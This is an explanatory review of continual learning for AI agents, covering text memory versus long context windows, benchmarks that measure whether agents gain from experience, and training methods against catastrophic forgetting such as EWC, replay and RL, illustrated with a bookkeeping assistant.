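Text works well for most of what the bookkeeper has to pass on, including facts such as a client's address, preferences such as where the purchase-order number goes, and procedures such as the steps for closing the monthly accounts. People already write such things down for new colleagues. Text is also more practical than a change to the model's weights, because the bookkeeper can check what the assistant has stored, correct it in a minute and give the same file to another assistant.

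It works less well for skills people can't explain. An experienced bookkeeper may sense from the tone of an email that a client is about to dispute a bill, but be unable to say which words suggest this. A file could hold examples of such emails instead of a rule. Patel's rewritten paragraph improved a model's next suggestions, so examples can convey some of what a description leaves out. But Claude Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart when given examples of Epoch AI's house style.

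Notes are probably less useful for patterns spread over thousands of cases. Suppose the firm wants to predict which customers will pay late, and the answer depends slightly on each of thirty factors, such as the size of the bill, the season and the customer's trade. No single invoice reveals much, so an agent that reads them one at a time and takes notes will probably record a few memorable cases and a rough rule about builders in winter. Training on all the records could give each factor an appropriate weight. However, an agent that can write software might get most of the same benefit by running a statistical analysis of the firm's accounts and saving the program as a skill. That analysis wouldn't help with the tone of emails, which isn't recorded as tabular data.

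Lambert's reply, that better records and longer context windows may be enough, applies to both problems. It suits his own case well, since a model that had read all his blog posts wouldn't need a description of his style. An experiment in computer science also suggests that good notes can help a lot. Pantea Karimi, a researcher at MIT, describes a system called Engram in which a series of fresh agents work on the same research problem, each passing on distilled lessons instead of its raw history. The work can continue for hundreds of trials. However, these agents can find out which lessons are right because the performance of a computer system is fairly easy to measure, while a bookkeeper's assistant may wait months to learn whether it judged a client's mood correctly.

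The reply also assumes that the relevant records fit in the model's context window. If each past invoice and the emails about it take up 2,000 tokens, a thousand of them take up two million, twice what GPT-6 Astra's window holds. A larger window would solve this, but the model would still have to process everything in it.

### What a long context costs

Language models use a calculation called attention to relate each token to the ones before it. In full attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one. Ten times as many tokens therefore means about a hundred times as many pairs. The arithmetic for reading a text is roughly

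$$C(n) = 2Nn + 2\ell d n^{2}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the text and N is the number of weights. The model's layers, of which there are ℓ, process the text one after another, and d is how many numbers represent a token in each layer. The first term is the ordinary work of running the text through the weights, and it grows in step with the length. The second is attention. Each pair of tokens takes about 4d operations per layer, and there are about n²/2 pairs.

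Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model from 2022, has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token. If a model of that shape could read very long texts, the cost would be:

| Tokens in the window | Operations for the weights | Operations for attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 13 × 10¹⁷ | 14.5 × 10¹⁷ |

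Attention is a small part of the arithmetic at 10,000 tokens, about half of it at 100,000 and 90% at a million. Reading a million tokens takes nearly a thousand times as much arithmetic as reading 10,000.

Developers have several ways to reduce this. The most common is to save the intermediate results for text the model has already read, so that it doesn't repeat the work for every new token. Providers also reuse these results between requests that begin with the same text, and charge less for that text. This suits a fixed collection of old invoices better than notes that change daily, because a change near the start of the window makes the saved results for everything after it useless. Developers therefore have a reason to put notes that change often near the end.

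Even with saved results, a long context takes a lot of computation and memory. Each new token still has to attend to everything before it, so with a million tokens in the window, the model in the table would need about twenty times as much arithmetic per new token as with a short prompt. At two bytes per number, the saved results would take up about 2.6 megabytes of memory per token, or 2.6 terabytes for the full million. Many models reduce this by having several parts of the attention calculation share the same saved numbers. If eight parts share one set, the total falls to about 330 gigabytes, which is still a lot to hold for one customer.

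Other methods avoid most of the comparisons. In the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, three out of four layers attend only to about the last 4,000 tokens, and the fourth attends to all earlier tokens. At a million tokens, that would cut the work of attention by nearly three-quarters. V3.2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a scoring step that takes little compute to choose only 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. Some newer models replace many of their attention layers with layers that compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, so the compute those layers need per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough to show which combination of these methods their current models use.

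Methods that reduce the compute needed for a long context can fail in the same ways as memory features. A scoring step that picks 2,048 tokens out of a million can miss the bookkeeper's one-line correction, just as a search of old chats can, and a fixed-size state loses detail as the text grows, as a summary does. For a firm that sends thousands of invoices a month, a one-line rule in the prompt is cheaper than a million tokens of history and more likely to work. A long context makes more sense when nobody knows in advance which old case will matter, such as when the firm is preparing for a dispute with a client and wants the model to read all the correspondence.

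## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

Saving a correction is useful only if the agent does better work because of it. To check this, a firm could have its invoice assistant prepare forty invoices while keeping its notes from one to the next, then prepare the same forty starting without notes each time, and compare the results. Most benchmarks test agents only the second way. The test software gives the agent a task, scores the result and erases whatever the agent has written before the next task. As Asawa pointed out in *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a conference talk, a model can score well this way without learning from experience. An agent that learns quickly and one that never learns will get the same score if they start out equally able.

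A test made of connected tasks doesn't by itself show whether an agent learns from experience. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments that build on one another, and the agent must pass each one to reach the next. It can keep notes throughout and revise each failed submission once. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would score about the same, passing 46% of the assignments and completing 24% of the tasks. The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require a matched run in which the agent loses its notes before each task.

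### How Continual Learning Bench isolates learning

The benchmark that Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Continual Learning Bench* includes a matched run of this kind. (An unrelated benchmark, CL-bench, tests whether a model can apply new information placed in its context window.) It has 301 tasks in six sequences:

| Work | Tasks | What the agent can discover | What changes along the way |
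|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels are in use, including ones that are silent for now | More channels become active |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | How a project's code and tests are organised | A second project replaces the first |
| Forecasting survival from a disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies measures different things |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | Where the data are and how they are coded | The database's structure changes halfway |
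| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | The opponent changes, and two earlier ones return |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows by product and city | The agent sees a different store each year |

Every sequence of tasks has a hidden structure that helps with later tasks and that no model could have learned in training. Otherwise, a stronger model could look like a better learner just because it had already learned the structure. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

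In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews without being told how the data are organised. Column names are abbreviated ("vrf" marks a verified purchase), and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores zero. A correct answer after nine queries therefore scores 0.40. If the agent remembers what it found, it might need only one query for a similar question later, which would score 0.93.

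After question 20, the researchers change the database. One change puts updated electronics prices in a new column but leaves the old column in place. An agent that relies on its memory can still query the old column and get a plausible but outdated price, with no error message.

### Gain, and how to compare it

The researchers run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every task. The gain is the score with experience minus the score without it. An unusually hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

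To compare systems with different starting points, the researchers divide the gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{with} - \bar{r}_{without}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}_{without}}$$

where the two r̄ terms are the average scores with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible average score. Suppose an invoice assistant averages 0.60 without its notes and 0.70 with them, and the maximum is 1. It gained 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, which is a normalised gain of 25%. An assistant that went from 0.20 to 0.40 would also have a normalised gain of 25%. One that scored 0.80 both times would do the best work of the three but have a gain of zero. The gain is negative if experience makes the work worse.

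On the database questions, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22.1 points out of 40 with experience and 8.2 without. It gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, or 44%.

### What the agents gained

None of the systems changes its weights. The simplest uses plain in-context learning, keeping the whole history in the context window for as long as it fits. In the notepad system, the model updates notes that the software shows it at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each task. The table gives the average normalised gain over the six sequences for eight of the twelve systems.

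| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Plain in-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
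| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms systems built to manage memory. That is clearly true of ACE, which cost the most and gained little. The notepad also did worse than plain in-context learning with both models in the table. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain in-context learning, though its total score was lower.

The online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives different figures from the paper. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 is ahead of plain in-context learning, 22.4% to 18.9%. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code and plain in-context learning are tied at 24.1%. The notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 is 15.6% on the leaderboard, twice the gain in the paper.

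Small differences in rank mean little. The paper's margins of error are mostly between 3 and 9 percentage points, and they don't include the noise in the scores without experience, because the researchers ran that version only once per system. On the database questions, GPT-5.4's score without experience ranged from 4.3 to 6.0 points across the four memory methods in the table, even though all four memories were empty.

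A gain of 25% also doesn't mean that the agent learned a quarter as well as a person would. Nobody has published human scores yet, though Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, is collaborating on some. A perfect score is unrealistic in some sequences, such as the bug-fixing one, where it would require solving every bug in a single step.

Gains varied widely between kinds of work. The top system's normalised gain, calculated from the paper's totals, was 71% in sales forecasting, 22% to 26% on the database, radio and software sequences, 7% in disease forecasting and 3% in poker. Sales forecasting alone accounts for nearly half of the system's average gain.

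With its notepad, Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting, about 75%, but the same set-up cut its poker winnings from 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) to 115. Growth rates in the sales data stay fixed, and the agent can save data and programs from one year to the next. This supports the idea that an agent could learn which customers pay late by writing and keeping a statistical program. In poker, an agent can infer a false rule from a few lucky hands, and a true rule stops working when the opponent changes.

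### How experience misled them

In the database sequence, agents often kept their early wrong beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. For example, an agent that assumes during the first question that all prices are in dollars may repeat that mistake on every later question about electronics.

In other cases, the agents revised their conclusions too easily. In one sales run, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next year's feedback, it concluded the opposite and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. By then it had a decade of experience to draw on, but it gave the latest result more weight than the long-run trend.

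Agents also failed to use information they had already seen. By the fifteenth disease study, one agent had come across variables such as family history and memory-test scores, which the new study didn't measure. The agent decided that patient groups defined by those variables didn't apply, gave 28 of the 36 groups the same survival estimates, and scored almost nothing.

A note can cause the first of these problems and fail to prevent the other two. Keeping the full history avoids losing information, but the model still has to give each part the right weight.

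Asawa and colleagues also tested how well systems carried old lessons into new conditions by separately measuring the gain on the first task after each change, when the agent has no experience of the new conditions. ACE and plain in-context learning with GPT-5.4 showed almost no gain on these tasks, so they seemed to improve mainly through repeated practice under the same conditions. However, the calculation gives these first tasks little weight because they are rare. In poker they are only 5 of the 120 hands, and one of those is the first hand of all, when the agent has no experience to use.

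### Learning new lessons without misusing old ones

The apparent benefit of memory also depends on how a test orders its tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026), a benchmark from Ohio State University, compares two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. One kind is designed so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, while the other doesn't guarantee this.

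The ordinary sequences barely distinguished one memory design from another. The sequences built so that old lessons would apply showed more clearly which designs picked up new lessons well. But on ordinary sequences, and on separate tasks held back for testing, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes made agents worse. A design can therefore do well on the purpose-built sequences and still do harm on other tasks.

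This is a trade-off between learning and retention. An agent that readily saves and applies new lessons adapts faster, but it also collects more bad lessons and may apply good ones in the wrong place. Shu and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by filtering out unreliable experiences before storage, but a strict filter might reject a correction that the bookkeeper made only once. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that storing lessons outside the weights doesn't remove this trade-off but changes its form. Saving a new note doesn't have to erase an old one, but the old one becomes harder to find as duplicates and contradictions accumulate.

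*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of retrieval over twelve rounds of code repair, in which several families of task recurred. The researchers kept the stored skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that worked well in its own family improved or damaged overall performance. The equivalent for the invoice assistant is to show it a client's rule only when the invoice is for that client.

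Other tests are closer to Monday's correction, because a user states a rule and later work depends on it. *MetaClaw* (2026) includes a test that simulates 30 workdays in an office whose rules change through user feedback, and each question comes with the result of the previous one. *SCLATE* (2026), which describes software for running such tests, used that test to compare ten models in three agent programs, with either the program's built-in memory or one of three added memory systems. Models differed widely in how they used the same program and memory, so a firm can't assume that a memory system that works well with one model will work well with another.

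### Ordinary tasks in one long session

Most of these tests give agents something to learn, but a user may also give an agent a series of unrelated tasks in one session. In *No Reset*, a study from Meta, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran two existing benchmarks this way, with up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks in a row. They compared every result with the same model's result on the same task in a fresh session.

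Average success barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and fell by 5.9 percentage points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. All three wrote 20% to 60% fewer output tokens. In the programming tasks, they opened fewer files because they were already familiar with the code. Long sessions aren't necessarily cheaper, though, because the model has to process a longer history each time. Results also became less dependable. GPT-5.4's average success in programming was almost unchanged, but the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 percentage points.

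Agents carried over mistakes along with useful work. In one session, an agent wrote a program to fetch a user's contacts, but the program stopped after 130 records. Agents reused the program, with its hidden limit, in later tasks. Across the three models, runs using programs with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using programs that checked whether they had retrieved everything. Harder tasks might have led agents to write worse programs, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

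Results got worse with a bigger context window. With a million-token window, the programming sessions kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and success fell below the fresh-session level by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. An agent shouldn't necessarily keep its whole history, even though plain in-context learning did well on Continual Learning Bench. Lambert hopes that larger windows will give models the information they need, but that also depends on models getting better at ignoring irrelevant information.

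Training can improve this. Froger and colleagues used RL to train a model called Muse Glimmer-30B in long sessions made up only of personal-assistant tasks, rewarding it for its results on both the current task and later ones. On the programming benchmark, working in one long session then lowered its success by 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 points when they trained the same model on isolated tasks from the same collection. The skill therefore carried over to a different kind of work. This training is close to what *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed.

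### What is known about newer models

In late November 2026, the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard listed no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models learn better. A more capable model doesn't automatically gain more from experience. Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, though their margins of error overlap.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported an experiment with the deck-building card game Slay the Spire. Giving the model memory files that lasted between sessions improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

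This measures gain, because it compares each model with and without memory. It suggests that newer models can get more out of much the same kind of notes, as people who expect steady progress without weight updates would predict. But a ratio doesn't show how large the gains were. Memory could have added 2 points to Opus 4.8's score and 6 to Fable 5's, or 10 and 30. A game also gives quicker feedback than most office work.

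Fable 5 also sometimes fails to use what it has stored. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, describes a case in which it risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution. Better notes wouldn't have helped, because the model didn't recognise that it should look at them.

### Learning inside one unfamiliar environment

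The fastest recent progress has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Later levels draw on what the player learned in earlier ones, so the player has to do some learning during the test.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can make a large difference. Other developers' models have improved at this kind of task too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 had its widest lead over other models on a test of learning in unfamiliar settings.

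These results show that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out new things from experience while its weights stay fixed, at least when it can experiment freely and see what each action does. Part of the improvement since March may come from better general methods for exploring an environment, which a model can learn in training and then apply to rules it has never seen. Such methods would still make it a better learner in use.

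But an ARC-AGI-3 score measures learning within one environment. It doesn't test whether the player can use what it learned in the next environment, or remember it months later. The rules also stay the same, so the player never has to notice that something it learned is no longer true. An office assistant has to retain what it learns and notice when it goes out of date, while thousands of irrelevant details accumulate. Byrnes's doubts about frozen models also concern learning over much longer periods than ARC-AGI-3 tests.

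The other tests don't cover months of real work either. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench has 120 tasks, each a single hand of poker. Asawa and colleagues kept their sequences short because longer ones cost more, take longer to run and are harder to validate. A firm that already uses an agent could run a longer test at little extra cost. Each month, it could give a sample of new jobs to two copies of the same model, one with all its accumulated notes and one with none. Someone who doesn't know which copy did the work could then grade the results.

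## Experiments on forgetting when a trained model is trained further

All the agents in those memory tests stored what they learned as text. The other way to make a correction last is to train the model on it, which can damage abilities it already has. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) say in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together.

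### Why training on one thing harms another

A language model uses the same weights for all its abilities, such as formatting an invoice, translating a letter and adding up a column of numbers. Each training step adjusts those weights to reduce the error on the current examples.

A model with two weights is enough to illustrate forgetting. Its output is 3w₁ + w₂ on an old task and w₁ + w₂ on a new task, and the right answer to both is 4. After training on the old task, both weights happen to be 1, so the model gets the old task right but answers 2 on the new one.

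Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally, because they contribute equally to the new answer. Raising each by 0.1 moves the new answer from 2 to 2.2, which is closer to the correct value of 4, but also moves the old answer from 4, which was correct, to 4.4. Training ends with both weights at 2, where the new answer is correct but the old one has risen to 8. Weights of 0 and 4 would have made both answers correct, but both pairs fit the new examples equally well, so training on those examples alone does not favor 0 and 4 over 2 and 2.

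Researchers often measure forgetting with a quantity called backward transfer:

$$BWT = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(a_{K,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

Here K is the number of tasks, a_{j,j} is the score on task j just after training on it, and a_{K,j} is the score on the same task after training on all K. If an assistant scores 90% on invoices, then trains on payment reminders and falls to 75% on invoices, its backward transfer is −15 points. This measure misses damage to abilities outside the task sequence, so careful researchers also test the model on general benchmarks or check whether its loss on general text has risen.

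### Elastic weight consolidation

The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference". One of the best-known remedies came from DeepMind. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, attached each weight to its old value with a kind of spring, and made the spring stiffer for weights that mattered more to the old task. They called this elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

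$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i}\right)^2$$

- L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task.
- θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of task A.
- F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the network's outputs on task A would change if weight i moved.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

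In the two-weight model, F is 9 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, the squares of their coefficients in the old task. With a very light penalty, nine-tenths of the total change is in w₂. The weights end near 1.2 and 2.8, which gives the right answer on the new task and 6.4 on the old one, compared with 8 without the penalty. EWC reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, because it penalizes changes to each weight separately and doesn't account for how lowering w₁ could cancel out a rise in w₂.

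Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. The network learned new scrambles while staying accurate on old ones. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first task fairly well but left the network unable to learn the second properly. On ten Atari games, an ordinary agent never got good at more than one game at a time, while an agent with EWC learned several. The EWC agent also had a few weights reserved for each game and a component that recognised which game it was playing. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on digit tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

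EWC has done less well in language models. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compared several methods for training a model further on medical text. Replay was the only existing method that resulted in about as little forgetting as the paper's own method.

### How much old data to replay

Replay means mixing old training data with the new. In the two-weight model, it leads training to the pair of weights that solves both tasks.

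| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Old answer (should be 4) | New answer (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old task only | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Then new task only | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Then new task with light EWC | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Then both tasks mixed | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each replayed example takes the place of a new one. In the medical experiment, raising the share of replayed examples from zero to half reduced forgetting, but it also steadily reduced how much the model learned about medicine.

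Mixing a small share of earlier training data into the new data, known as replay, seems to be effective. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-type models on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens of each. A low rate of replay was a better use of computing power than a larger model, but a high rate was a worse use.

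In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained models with 4 billion to 35 billion weights on legal or German text. When they trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on legal text, with a tenth of the training data set aside for replay, its loss on general text rose by 0.075. On average, it then gave the correct next token in general text about 7% less probability than before.

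Their own method adjusts the share of replay during training. It scores each old example by how much worse the model now predicts it than it did originally, and each new example by how much worse the model predicts it than a specialist model already trained on the new text. Each batch consists of the examples with the highest scores. There is no replay at first, because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet, and replay increases as the model forgets. With this method, the Qwen model learned the legal text equally well, and its general loss rose by only 0.031. When a 12-billion-weight model learned German, the share of replay was 24%. The method takes more compute, because the developer has to train the specialist first and score about twice as many examples as the model trains on.

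Forgetting depends on the variety of the replayed text as well as the amount. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with invented biographies in which replaying two texts about each of half the people preserved less knowledge than spreading the same amount of replay across more people.

A firm that downloads an open model usually can't get its pretraining data. Chen and colleagues say that storing old samples can also raise privacy problems. Marek, Cho and colleagues found in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that the model can often write its own replay data. Given only the marker that opens a text, a billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 produced plausible research abstracts, stories and programs. The researchers then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips, with a penalty for changing its predictions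 on the text it had produced. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replaying another model's pretraining data with ordinary training caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn that unfamiliar text too.

Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. If the small example model had only the weight w₁, the old task would require w₁ = 4/3 and the new task w₁ = 4, so no mixture of data could satisfy both. Marek and colleagues found something similar in language models with 6 million weights. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Pretraining small models on so much extra text may therefore make them harder to update, though the small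 Llama 3 was pretrained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, well below 17,000.

### RL's Razor

How a developer trains the model on the new task also affects how much it forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce outputs written by people or other models, while in on-policy RL it learns from outputs it has just produced. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two in *RL's Razor* by training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. RL left scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them whenever it reached similar success on the new task.

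They found that forgetting tracked how far the model's outputs had moved from the original model's, according to this measure:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to output y when the input is x, and π is the probability after training. The average is over inputs from the new task, τ. This is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

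Suppose a model has to end business emails politely. At first it writes "Kind regards" 80% of the time, "Best wishes" 10% of the time and something unsuitable 10% of the time. RL rewards both polite endings, so it might change the shares to 88%, 11% and 1%, giving a D of 0.14. If all the examples for supervised fine-tuning end with "Best wishes", the shares might become 4%, 95% and 1%. The emails would be just as polite, but D would be 2.40.

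In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on D accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, D accounted for 71%. In the small experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage seems to come mainly from staying close to what the model already does. This is one reason researchers are interested in self-distillation, which also trains a model on its own outputs.

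*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains part of the problem with a simplified mathematical model. If the training data show only the new behaviour, the best fit never uses the old one, even when the trained model could represent both. For example, training an invoice assistant further on only one client's invoices would do nothing to preserve the other formats it had learned.

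Later work supports the idea that the source of the examples matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used examples from a large Qwen model to fine-tune a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the smaller Qwen model, which beat the RL-trained models on a hard science test outside its training.

### Disputes over why RL forgets less

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests made RL look better than it is. One test used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have been pretrained on similar material. Luo and colleagues instead trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on five recent tasks that combine images and text, such as medical questions and navigation. The table gives average accuracy. GRPO and GSPO are common RL methods, and CPO is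 the team's own.

| Method | Just after each task | After all five tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

RL clearly causes forgetting, but both common RL methods caused much less of it than supervised fine-tuning. CPO, which is related to EWC, discourages changes to the weights that earlier tasks changed most.

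Luo and colleagues also dispute the measure, arguing that forgetting depends on how much a model's outputs change on the old tasks, and that the change on the new task is a good substitute only when the tasks are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could do before further training.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, partly repeated the original experiment with the same 3-billion-weight model and science questions. RL again preserved more old ability, but this time its outputs moved further from the original model's than those of supervised fine-tuning did. This does not clearly contradict *RL's Razor*, because the team started RL from the fine-tuned model instead of the original one and measured movement on the old benchmarks instead of the new task.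 The result is harder to reconcile with Luo's view, although Luo's mathematics only sets an upper limit on forgetting for a given amount of movement. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest looking inside the network, where the RL model kept about 68% of the attention components that the original relied on for the science questions, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

Forgetting can also happen within a single round of RL. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems and found that a model kept learning to solve new ones while losing the ability to solve others in the same training set. Average accuracy therefore rose less than it could have.

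So RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning has held up in several small models, while the explanation for it remains unsettled.

### A sequence of adapters on small models

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can remove it to recover the original model. But while in use, it can cause as much forgetting as any other training. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, than with full training.

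Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, studied models small enough to run on a laptop. They trained one adapter on three tasks in a row, with 500 examples of each and no replay. The tasks were classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. The starting scores in this table are calculated from the gains they report.

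| Model | Average accuracy before | After three tasks | After the reverse order | Backward transfer, original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 32% | 41% | −19 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43% | 49% | 50% | −5 points |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38% | 59% | 57% | +3 points |

The same procedure made Qwen much better and Gemma worse. Gemma's result also depended heavily on the order of the tasks. A firm therefore can't assume that a procedure safe for one model is safe for another.

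In the original order, training on arithmetic made all three models 11 to 21 points worse at arithmetic itself, so forgetting does not explain all the damage. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps. Training on a bookkeeper's corrections could have a similar effect if they contained only the corrected total.

Paula and colleagues also measured how much each model's outputs had changed on a fixed set of questions. Models whose outputs had changed more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reverse order. With nine results in each order, a large change is a reasonable warning sign of lower accuracy, but not a reliable one.

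### Loss of plasticity

A network can keep its old abilities and still get worse at learning new ones. Dohare and colleagues showed this by training networks to tell apart one pair of object types after another, such as cats and houses. The pairs came from 1,000 types, and each had 1,200 training pictures. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88% right on the early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

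A model can lose abilities with further training even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant learning to walk improved for about 3 million training steps, but then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Many of the units in the networks' layers had gone dormant, meaning they contributed almost nothing.

Continual backpropagation, the team's remedy, resets a few little-used units during training. It keeps a running score for each unit:

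$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

where h is the unit's output and the w_k are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit that outputs 0.5 through weights totalling 0.2 contributes 0.1, while one that outputs 2 through weights totalling 3 contributes 6. The algorithm occasionally picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The reset unit then adds nothing to the output until training finds a use for it, and a grace period protects it from another immediate reset. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one replacement every 200 steps.

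In that experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of picture, adding five at a time. With standard training, it ended 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation closed the gap. Penalising large weights, a much simpler method, also preserved plasticity in the picture-pair test.

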